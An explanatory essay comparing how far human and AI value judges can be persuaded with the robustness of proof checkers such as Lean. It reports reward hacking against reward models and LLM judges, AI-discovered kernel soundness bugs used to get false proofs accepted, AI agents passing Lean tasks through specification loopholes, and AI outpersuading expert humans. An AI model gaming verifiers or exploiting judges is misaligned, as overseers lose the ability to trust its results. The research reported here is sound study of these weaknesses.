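# How far human judges of value can be persuaded, compared with mechanical proof checkers

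## Checking a proof and judging whether an outcome is good

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want. Most alignment methods depend on a judge, either a person or a program standing in for one, to rate a system's outputs. Developers then train the system to produce outputs that rate higher. Some researchers find this promising because judging an answer usually takes less skill than producing one. If that holds generally, judges of modest ability could keep a far more capable system doing what people want.

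Mathematical proof is the model case of checking. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so eloquence has no effect on the result. A value judge is a person who decides whether an answer, action or outcome is good, or which of two is better. Wording, order of presentation, a confident tone and emotional appeals can all influence this person's decision. How much they do so matters a good deal for whether judging can keep up with producing.

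### Why checking is often cheaper than finding

Someone trying to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller numbers could test the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed at the twenty-third, which is 83. Checking the answer "83 times 97" takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. Nobody has published a method by which an ordinary computer could factor a well-chosen 600-digit number in a reasonable time, yet the same computer can multiply the two factors in far less than a second.

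P versus NP is the general question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. Logicians have proved that no program can decide, for every statement in ordinary logic, whether a proof of it exists, but a short program can check any particular proof line by line.

### What a proof checker does

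Mathematicians who want a machine to check their work use a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq). The user writes the theorem in a formal language and builds the proof using tactics, which are programs that search for the next steps. According to Rocq's manual, the tactics gradually assemble a "proof term", a complete record of the proof, which the kernel then verifies. The kernel is the small part of a proof checker that makes the final decision and that users have to trust. If a step claims to derive B from "if A then B" together with A, the kernel checks whether the two occurrences of A match, and rejects the proof if they don't.

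The division of labour means that the clever parts can be as unreliable as they like. A tactic may be enormously complicated, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that nobody needs to trust it, since it has to deliver a proof in the kernel's own language. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a page from a university course, puts the guarantee in one line:

$$\text{successful QED} \Longrightarrow \operatorname{check}((),\,p,\,A)=\mathsf{true}$$

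Here *A* is the statement the user set out to prove, *p* is the complete proof term, and the empty brackets mean that the proof uses no extra assumptions. A bug in the search can waste time or produce a failed proof, but it cannot turn a failed proof into a theorem.

Users want a kernel to be sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Soundness depends on the particular software, and programmers have found bugs in real proof checkers. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, even after the strictest available check, a user still has to trust that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that the surrounding tools work, and that nobody made an error in writing down the theorem. The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends the stricter checks for proofs that might actively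 mislead.

A kernel with no bugs will still accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting routine works, but states only that its output is in ascending order. A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, so the kernel will accept the proof. The difference between a formal statement and what its writer meant is called a specification gap. A person has to notice it, because the kernel has nothing to compare the statement with.

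### Judges in AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that human raters prefer. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. Developers then train the main model (the "policy") to score well with the reward model. An LLM judge is a language model that grades outputs in place of a human. It costs much less than a human rater, and developers use it both to rank finished models and to supply reward during training.

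Both arrangements leave room for reward hacking, which means raising a judge's score without improving what the judge's users wanted to measure. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) reports a mild case in a comparison of two policies, one trained on the researchers' own reward model and the other on UltraRM-13B. The UltraRM-13B policy wrote longer answers and lost more accuracy on academic benchmarks, but it still beat the other policy on Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by a language model. The researchers suspect that UltraRM-13B favours code with many comments, which look helpful but which human evaluators find useless.

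Researchers can show that a judge's high score is undeserved only if they have ground truth, an answer known independently of the judge. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) built a toy setting in which ground truth is always available. They hid a four-step arithmetic program, and the first judge scored each candidate program by running it and counting how many of eight input–output pairs it reproduced. The second judge was a simple statistical model, fitted to 1,000 scored examples, that estimated a program's quality from its operations and length without running it. The researchers then had each judge select the program it scored highest from a growing pool.

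With only one candidate, the true quality of the pick was 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. Picking by execution from 2,048 candidates raised it to 0.831. When the statistical judge picked, its scores kept rising as the pool grew, but the true quality of its picks peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 by 2,048. In a larger version of the experiment, true quality levelled off instead of collapsing, so the size of the loss depends on the setting.

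Something similar happens in RLHF itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites experiments in which optimising too hard against a fixed reward model made performance worse. Collecting fresh human comparisons on the policy's current outputs helps. But a reward model trained alongside one policy may not work for training a completely new policy.

### Millidge's argument

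In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that the ability to judge outcomes should generalise further, and more robustly, than the ability to bring them about. A skill generalises when it still works in situations that training did not cover. Millidge gave five reasons for doubting the opposite, pessimistic view, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had set out. On their view, reality corrects a system's false beliefs and failed plans in any situation, but nothing corrects its values in the same way, so its competence will generalise further than its good behaviour.

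1. Reward models are small and easy to train. Often they amount to a little network, or even a single linear layer, on top of the main model, and they have never been the focus of serious training effort. Language models also seem to judge whether situations are ethical in a way "not obviously worse than human judgements".
2. Uncertainty is easier to handle for a judge. A judge who is unsure about an outcome can assume that it is bad and will generally do fine. A system that has to act must explore, and must guard against uncertainty in just the right way.
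3. Complexity theory favours the judge. Verifying a proof is much easier than generating one, and Millidge takes this to be a fundamental feature of reality that maps "to some extent" onto the distinction between alignment and capabilities.
4. People's troubles come from not knowing what they want and from being unable to get it. Very few come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one, and far more people criticise outcomes than manage to produce them.
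5. Young children know what they want, and know when things are going wrong, even in situations new to them. The ability to do anything about it comes years later.

All five rest on the idea that values are fairly simple and that people discuss them a great deal, so a model that learns from human writing picks them up mostly as a by-product. Millidge did not claim that this solves alignment, and he left open which values to instil and how. He also conceded that a reward model may have adversarial weaknesses. A policy could find them if it optimises directly against the reward model without regularisation (a penalty for straying too far) and has much more representational power than the reward model. He added that this gap in power is typical of current systems.

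A reward model can be small, cheap to build and accurate on a fixed test, and its developers still won't know how well it will work once a policy starts optimising against it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) describes an experiment that trained the same small language model against several reward models. The more accurate reward models were not necessarily better teachers, and early in training one imperfect reward model worked better than the ground truth. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies language models that serve as reward models. In one of its comparisons, a judge with 79.2% accuracy on a fixed test gave better training reward than a later, more accurate version of the same judge.

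The observations about children and critics have a similar limit. Most situations a child meets were not produced by a search for whatever would win the child's approval. Assuming the worst when in doubt only works if the judge has doubts, and a persuasive case for a bad outcome removes them.

The appeal to proof is the most interesting of the five, but the analogy holds only in part. Reddy M and Karmakar ask three things of a good verifier. Its acceptances should track the truth, it should take much less effort to run than the generator, and a generator that trains against it should not be able to collect reward for false claims. A sound proof checker has all three properties; as they put it, nobody can flatter one. Complexity theory covers the effort of checking but assumes the other two properties, because the "check" in its theorems is a fixed procedure that gives the same result whoever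 submits the solution and however they present it. A person may well judge an outcome quickly and with little effort, but whether that person is also hard to fool is a separate, empirical question. Reddy M and Karmakar hold that human raters, reward models and LLM judges all fail under enough optimisation pressure, though their experiments test only the machine judges.

Even how much effort judging saves over producing depends on what the judge has to assess. In an online discussion of Millidge's argument, one critic pointed out that a programmer can review a colleague's finished code much faster than write it. But the same programmer may be unable to tell whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the whole plan, and may find it even harder to tell whether the company is heading in the right direction. A defender of the argument replied that such cases are the exception. Judging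 whether a future is good seems closer to judging a company's direction than to reviewing code, so the reply is hard to accept without evidence.

### Inputs that mislead the judge

The objection that human judgment is not robust to misleading inputs predates Millidge's argument. In October 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that human judgment will be surprisingly bad on many inputs, because of trickery, threats or flaws in the interface that collects the judgment. One of his examples was the unreasonably compelling argument, which convinces people without giving them a good reason to be convinced. He thought aggressive optimisation for human approval would probably lead to such inputs. A model trained to imitate or please people will also make their mistakes.

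Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing writer on AI safety, developed the idea in two posts of 13 and 16 December 2018, listed in *Human-AI Safety*, an index on the online forum LessWrong. He started from adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. An AI that sincerely tried to help might put people in situations so new that their values gave essentially random answers, offer them options they could not resist, or produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a blunter version, which compares a human to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed its safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs.

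Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation, where he thought the attacker had the advantage. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the new values, but a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that.

One respondent found the analogy weaker than it seems, because people can reason slowly and explicitly and should be able to detect when they are facing something strange. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, but replied that both can err in the same direction. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which even human persuaders had got past this safeguard, though neither he nor the respondent offered measurements.

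In AI training, manipulation can arise without anyone intending it. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* points out that when an overseer supplies the feedback, as in RLHF, exploiting the overseer is part of the training objective. Reddy M and Karmakar saw a version of this with LLM judges that graded computer code. A language model that tried to inflate the judge's scores failed, but by selecting among honest attempts, the researchers could find ones that the judge overrated by 0.53. One proposed way to protect the judge is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks the winner.

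### Persuadability, random error and good reasons

Persuadability is how much a judge's verdict changes with features of the presentation that have no bearing on the merits of what is being judged. An experimenter can measure it by keeping the content the same, varying the presentation (such as the order of two options or the confidence of the tone), and counting how often the verdict changes. Two other things also change verdicts and are easily confused with persuadability.

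One is random error. A teacher who gives the same essay 6 on Monday and 7 on Tuesday is unreliable, but no student can exploit the difference, and an average over many teachers mostly removes it. Reddy M and Karmakar's mathematics shows what such noise costs. Let *G* be the true quality of a candidate and *P* the judge's score, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the two follow a joint normal distribution and a developer keeps the candidate with the highest score out of *N*, the expected true quality of that candidate is

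$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max P] \approx \rho\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

A judge with ρ = 0.5 therefore delivers half of what a perfect judge would from the same pool. To make up the difference, the developer needs a pool of about $N^{1/\rho^2}$ candidates, here the fourth power of *N*, although for small pools this formula overstates the required size by as much as 24 times. In this model a larger pool always helps, whereas true quality fell with the judge that never ran the programs. For quality to fall, the errors need a pattern, so that a harder search turns up more of the answers that the judge overrates. Persuadability is an error with such a pattern, which makes it more dangerous than noise of the same size.

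A change of mind can also be justified. Someone who stops supporting a building project after learning that its budget leaves out a year of wages has responded to a fact that bears on the project's merits. A judge who never changed their mind in this way would be useless. To distinguish justified changes from unjustified ones, Christiano suggested that an evaluation has gone wrong if a person who fully understood how they were convinced would not think they should have been.

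The test works well in clear cases, since few people would stand by a verdict after learning that it depended on which option came first. It is harder to apply when a vivid description of one family's suffering sways a reader who had been unmoved by the statistics. The reader may have been emotionally manipulated, or may have finally understood what the statistics meant. Informed people could disagree about which happened, and the test can't settle their disagreement.

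### Why most experiments use factual questions

Researchers usually measure a judge's performance by judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. This requires known correct answers, which researchers have for questions about arithmetic, the contents of a text or whether a program runs. Most experiments on judges use factual questions like these because there is no set of known correct answers about whether an outcome is good.

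Experiments can measure how far people can be persuaded on questions of value. If a person approves of a policy under one wording and rejects the same policy under another, an experimenter can tell that at least one of the verdicts is wrong without knowing which. But when a person changes their view of a moral question after hearing an argument, the experimenter can record the change and has no independent way to judge whether it is an improvement or a mistake.

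Any conclusion about value questions drawn from judge accuracy is therefore an inference, and it could err in either direction. People may be easily persuaded on a factual question they know nothing about but hold firm on a moral conviction. But someone with a false belief about a fact may later discover the truth, while it is much less clear what would correct someone misled by a clever argument about what is good.

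## A false disproof that the Lean proof checker accepted

### Following the kernel through a short proof

A proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" takes two lines in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states the theorem, with ∧ for "and" and → for "implies". The second line is the proof term. Lean treats a proof of an implication as a function that takes in a proof of the left side and returns a proof of the right side. This function takes in a proof of "p and q", calls it `h`, and puts its two halves back together in the opposite order. The kernel works through the term piece by piece:

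1. It records that `h` is a proof of "p and q".
2. `h.right` extracts the second half of `h`, so it is a proof of q.
3. `h.left` extracts the first half, so it is a proof of p.
4. `And.intro` joins two proofs into a proof of "the first and the second". Here its inputs prove q and p, in that order, so the result proves "q and p".
5. The whole function therefore turns a proof of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p". The kernel compares this with the statement in the first line, finds that they match, and accepts.

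Someone who forgot to change the order and wrote `And.intro h.left h.right` would get "p and q" at the fourth step, so the comparison at the end would fail and the kernel would reject the proof.

Someone might add a comment to the faulty version calling the argument elegant and claiming that three famous mathematicians have approved it. Lean discards comments before it builds the proof term, so the kernel never receives them. The theorem's name does reach the kernel, but only as a label, so the kernel would still reject the proof if the theorem were renamed `certainly_true`.

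As with tactics, nobody needs to trust the AI models that now propose proofs. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that a better model finds a valid proof sooner but doesn't affect which candidates are valid.

### The Collatz case

All this assumes that the kernel does what its programmers intended. In July 2026 it did not.

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

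On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. The kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs, both accepted it. Lean can also list a proof's axioms, the statements assumed without proof. The list for this proof was empty, according to the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026).

Kumar was not trying to deceive mathematicians for long. He had co-written a rival checker, Candle, and cheekily used the bug in launching a company built on Candle, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a LessWrong post by two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas. Anyone who reviewed the proof, including the AI model Claude, could find the cheat, according to the post.

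On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False. In Lean, False is a proposition that should have no proof, and anyone who has one can derive every other statement, including 0 = 1. The reduction removed the Collatz conjecture and left only the fault in the kernel. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, described what followed in a postmortem on 1 August, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the forum Tildes. The developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. The repaired version, Lean 4.32.2, is dated the same day.

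The bug concerned inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. Such a definition can be nested, with the new type appearing inside an existing one. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle the list, the kernel generates and checks an auxiliary type, a version of "list" made for trees. Some types have a phantom parameter, which is part of the type's description but isn't used to build its members. The kernelropped phantom parameters when it generated the auxiliary type, so it didn't check what the user had put there. A user could put an expression there that broke Lean's rules and, some steps later, use it to prove False.

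Ordinary source code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads source code checks those arguments itself. Kumar's proof bypassed that check with a metaprogram, which runs while Lean processes a file and can pass definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura classified the problem as an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

### Why the second checker also failed

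Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in a different programming language from the official kernel, and nanoda checked the place that the kernel missed. But a version one week out of date had another bug: it did not verify the type name in a projection, the operation that extracts one component from a compound object. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that the official kernel did not check. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

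In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the mass production of machine-made proofs, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) attribute nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots". De Moura's account contradicts this, since it describes two unrelated bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, would have been a better example for them, because it did have the kernel's bug. Its developers had ported that part of the code from the official kernel.

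The distinction affects how much a second checker helps. One trick works on both checkers if they share a flaw, but if their flaws are unrelated, an attacker has to find both and combine them in a single proof. That is harder, but an attacker can deliberately look for such a combination, so a second checker protects less against attacks than against honest mistakes. In its notes for version 4.32.2, Lean (2026) therefore urged anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

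### The other bugs of 2026

The Collatz bug was one of a series. A week earlier, Lean 4.32.1 had fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. In August, Lean 4.33.0 fixed three more soundness bugs and a possible fourth. One of the three arose when a user chose a name that clashed with one the kernel generated internally for nested types, so the choice of name could affect whether the kernel accepted a proof.

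Version 4.33.1 followed on 21 August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find a flaw in how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons. To save time, the kernel recorded which expressions it had found equal and chained these results together, so if *a* equalled *b* and *b* equalled *c*, it treated *a* as equal to *c*. But its comparison procedure sometimes fails to identify equal expressions as equal. With the chaining, the same comparison could therefore fail on its own but succeed after two others. According to Lean's release notes, an OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different proofs of False.

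Of these bugs, this one comes closest to an order effect, in which a judge's verdict depends on what came before. Since the repair, the kernel stores only the answer for each exact pair, so earlier questions no longer affect the answers to later ones. nanoda had caught both exploits anyway.

The official kernel had another bug. To check whether an expression was a proposition, the kernel simplified the expression's type and inspected the result. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel returned "no" instead of an error, and a bogus proof could exploit the wrong result to derive False. nanoda accepted that proof too. The developers believed that lean4lean did not have the bug. They also found that a copy of the faulty code remained elsewhere in the official kernel, and fixed it separately.

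Some of the weaknesses were in the software that the checker's logic runs on. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could overflow a counter and corrupt the kernel's memory. Older versions of the library that Lean used for very large numbers also had bugs that could produce wrong results. Checkers that used a different runtime and library were unaffected, which is a good reason to have several checkers.

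Other proof assistants have had bugs too. In early 2026, work with Claude Opus 4.6 turned up seven in Rocq. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, another widely used proof assistant, and in many others. De Moura, quoted by Brossard, commented that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting such bugs.

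Kang and Kim give a logical reason to expect more. One valid proof shows that a theorem is provable, but a kernel's soundness is a claim about every input anyone could submit. No number of passed tests can establish it, and a single accepted proof of False refutes it. An attacker therefore needs only one success, and can run an AI system until it finds one.

### Defences

The oldest defence is a small kernel, since people can inspect a short program more thoroughly than a long one. Inductive types make this defence harder because they are useful but complicated, and several of the 2026 bugs were in the code that handles them. The developers have since added a safeguard for some of that code. The kernel now checks the rules it generates for reasoning about a new inductive type, which it used to install unchecked.

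Independent checkers are the second defence. Developers can compare them using the Lean Kernel Arena, which runs each checker on both valid and bogus proofs. According to the arena's *sonanoda* page, this experimental variant of nanoda accepted 100 of 102 valid proofs and rejected all 49 bogus ones. A checker is unsound only if it accepts a bogus proof, so wrongly rejecting a valid one is just a nuisance.

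A third tool, Comparator, guards against tricks that don't involve the kernel's logic. It compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and permits only a fixed list of axioms. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS OPEN*, used a similar tool, SafeVerify, to grade language models on 492 open conjectures about whole-number sequences. The models worked in one sealed environment, and their proofs were compiled in a second and checked in a third, so a model could not affect the verdict by tampering with its own copy of Lean. SafeVerify also required every definition to match the original, so that a model could not make a conjecture trivial by redefining a term.

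SafeVerify accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 conjectures. Adamczewski repeated the check with Comparator, which rejected solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources, bringing the total to 144.

A fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why the list of axioms matters. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when *n* is greater than 2. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a very short "proof" that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. It exploited a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition returned nothing, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Together these results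 implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used an option that accepts the results of compiled code. Lean records this as an extra axiom. Printing the proof's axioms would have shown it next to the three standard ones, and a tool that permits only those three would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

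This defence could not stop the Collatz proof, which needed no extra axiom. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2, the bug worked even against Comparator, which relies on a kernel for its final check. A more ambitious remedy is to prove a checker correct, as has been done for Candle. Mario Carneiro and others are working towards such a proof for lean4lean, but parts are still missing, including nested inductive types.

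### When the theorem is the wrong one

Even a perfect kernel would leave the specification gap. DeMillo and Lipton illustrate it with Euler's formula, in which the number of corners of a solid with flat faces, minus its edges, plus its faces, equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler did not have such shapes in mind, but mathematicians took about a hundred years to find a definition that excluded them. A proof checker would have rejected every attempt to prove the formula for "all solids", but it could not have determined which solids Euler meant.

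The gap is common in the benchmarks that developers use to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, scanned 13 published variants of five of these benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible defects and certified 398 of them mechanically, for example by finding numbers for which a supposed theorem is false. Many variants contain the same problems, so the totals are not an error rate. More than half of the certified defects came from a single benchmark, ProverBench.

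Many of the flagged statements looked fine to a human reader. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore look the same in Lean but mean something different. One statement in the benchmark CombiBench was meant to assume that a certain period was the smallest possible, but the assumption as written was impossible to satisfy. A theorem with an impossible assumption is easy to prove because there are no cases to which it applies.

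Such defects distort scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with certified defects that made them unprovable as written, and corrected them by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. The researchers also found that provers scored lower on a benchmark whose overly weak statements had been strengthened.

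AI provers also find the loopholes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention that the AI system Aristotle "solved" one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems with a trivial proof, because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the weakness before. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of AI research agents that got Lean to accept 34 of 71 tasks by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. These cases are reward hacking, although the checker worked correctly.

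Other AI systems can help to review statements, but so far they are poor final judges. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known errors. It detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three wrongly formalised statements that an AI agent missed in several rounds of review. As the agent kept failing to prove them, it proposed increasingly drastic rewrites of the proofs. A person eventually showed with counterexamples that the statements themselves were false.

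Formal checking still catches problems that informal review misses. While formalising a manuscript for *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol found and repaired gaps in the argument that several independent AI reviews had missed. The Lean code compiled, but a later comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of its main theorem relied on assumptions that the paper did not make.

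Projects can automate part of this comparison. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) looked for defects such as theorems that quietly assumed their own conclusions or held only in a degenerate case. It combined five kinds of checks with a mathematical review of what the statements meant. That review depends on a reader's judgment, and readers see comments and names that don't affect the kernel. A reassuring description beside a subtly wrong definition could well mislead them, although none of these projects measured how often this happens. A rubric for grading essays or chatbot answers has a similar gap between what its authors wrote and what they wanted.

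### How much of the guarantee survives

Each false proof that the Lean kernel accepted exploited a specific fault in the software, and the same input would have worked whoever submitted it. Rhetoric therefore can't get a false proof past a proof checker, but an input designed to exploit a programming error can, and AI systems have become good at designing such inputs.

DeMillo and Lipton think that this is enough to undermine the whole enterprise. Lean's manual already lists what users must trust, and they add the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system it runs on. They also point out that AI systems produce more proofs than anyone can read, and that if one false result gets into a shared library, everything built on it becomes suspect. They are right that checking moves trust elsewhere rather than removing the need for it. But they also claim that the number of proofs guarantees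 that most flaws will go undetected, and the record of 2026 gives little support to that claim for flaws in the kernel. Nobody can count the flaws that remain hidden, but the same AI systems that produce all these proofs also found several of the kernel's bugs, and developers repaired the known ones within days or weeks.

A kernel bug is also unusually easy to deal with once someone has found it. Gopinathan's small proof of False behaved the same way on every computer with an affected version, so the developers could see exactly what went wrong and confirm that their fix worked. Every user who installs the new version gets the fix. Because a formal proof is a complete record, users can also recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel, as Brossard advised organisations with security-critical proofs to do. People have no comparable update, so when one reader learns to see through a misleading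 argument, the next can still be misled by it. Human judges may also share errors that a second opinion will not reveal.

How quickly people will spot the next false proof is less certain. In their LessWrong post, Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone exposes it. Max expects this to happen because developers train AI systems on tasks that Lean grades, and systems trained this way learn to cheat. Thomas, who writes metaprograms for Lean, also expects more soundness bugs but thinks experts will catch the proof in time. They can examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and an exploit that gets past the kernel usually looks wrong in at least one of them. For instance, writing out the malformed definition in the Collatz proof as ordinary source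 code produces an error. He concedes that his analysis barely covers attacks through a misstated theorem.

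## AI systems against expert human persuaders

AI systems now seem to be better than expert human persuaders at changing people's minds, whereas nobody can talk a proof checker into accepting a bad proof. The main evidence for this advantage over human experts comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in which persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before they collected any data.

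### The persuaders and the measurement

The 295 human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to professionals. Some had won a four-round online persuasion tournament, which the researchers held to find talented amateurs. Others had debated at world championships or worked as canvassers for a British fundraising company. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, received the topics a week in advance and competed for cash prizes. The AI persuaders were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

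In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, legalise assisted suicide or raise the state pension age. The researchers instructed the models to argue with facts and evidence. Participants exchanged typed messages with their partner for a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told them whether the partner was human. Before and after the conversation, they answered three questions about the policy on scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the answers. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

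The researchers then fitted this statistical model:

$$\text{post} \sim \text{pre} + \text{issue} + \text{group} + \text{attempt} + (1\mid\text{persuader}) + (1\mid\text{persuadee})$$

In this notation, a person's score after the conversation depends on their score before it, the issue, the group (AI, human or control) and the number of conversations they had already held. The "group" term is the persuader's effect in points. The last two terms in the notation allow for some persuaders being better than others and some listeners being easier to move.

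AI was more persuasive than every group of human experts. The canvassers moved people 6.9 points further than the control conversation did (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.5), and AI moved them 5.9 points further than the canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5).

### Coached debaters and a slower AI

The researchers gave the debaters a coaching tool and a second chance, but the AI still won. The tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, look through their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments.

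The coached debaters did tie with an AI restricted to the speed and message length of a human debater. The targets were 51 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds. The models were bad at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day to bring the overall average to 51. For example, if messages in the first 40% of the conversations had averaged 61 words, the target for the rest would have dropped to about 44.

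Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the quantity of information it provides. An automated fact-checking system counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the restricted one. Across all the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. The listeners' ratings fit this explanation too. The restriction lowered their ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they felt they had learned by about 12 points, but lowered their ratings of how well they felt understood by only half as much.

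This is good evidence, though it doesn't isolate the effect of information. A length limit also removes examples, replies to objections and friendly remarks, and a long, fast answer may impress people for reasons unrelated to its facts.

An earlier and much larger study provides a better test. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) covered 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, was less persuasive than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

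Strategies that produced more claims generally persuaded better, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The estimated correlation was 0.76, but it was very imprecise, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99, because there were only eight strategies to compare.

### Persuading people to give money

Because people can report an attitude without giving anything up, the fourth experiment of 2026 used real money. Participants talked about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers' company had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023.

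In the June 2026 version of the paper, AI increased the average gift by 17.2 pence over the control group (11.3 to 23.1) and the canvassers increased it by 6.4 pence (0.0 to 12.8), which makes the AI nearly three times as effective. In a revised version from November, the increases are 21.3 and 6.6 pence, a ratio of more than three. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from zero to almost 13 pence. The difference between the two effects is more certain, at 10.8 pence in the June version (6.4 to 15.1).

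The quantity of information may not explain this result. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by the same group, found that conversations with AI have sizable effects on political behaviour. But conversations packed with information, which change attitudes most, were less effective at getting people to act. For the donation experiment, the researchers therefore told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve. Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on six other methods that the researchers had not asked it to use, such as stirring emotions and helping participants plan how to give.

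### Is it a defect to be moved by information?

Changing one's mind in response to relevant facts doesn't count as persuadability, so if AI persuades by informing people, a large effect might even be good.

Listeners can't check the information as it arrives, because 37 claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds. They can only notice that one side seems to have many good points, which is a poor guide when the speaker has chosen which points to mention.

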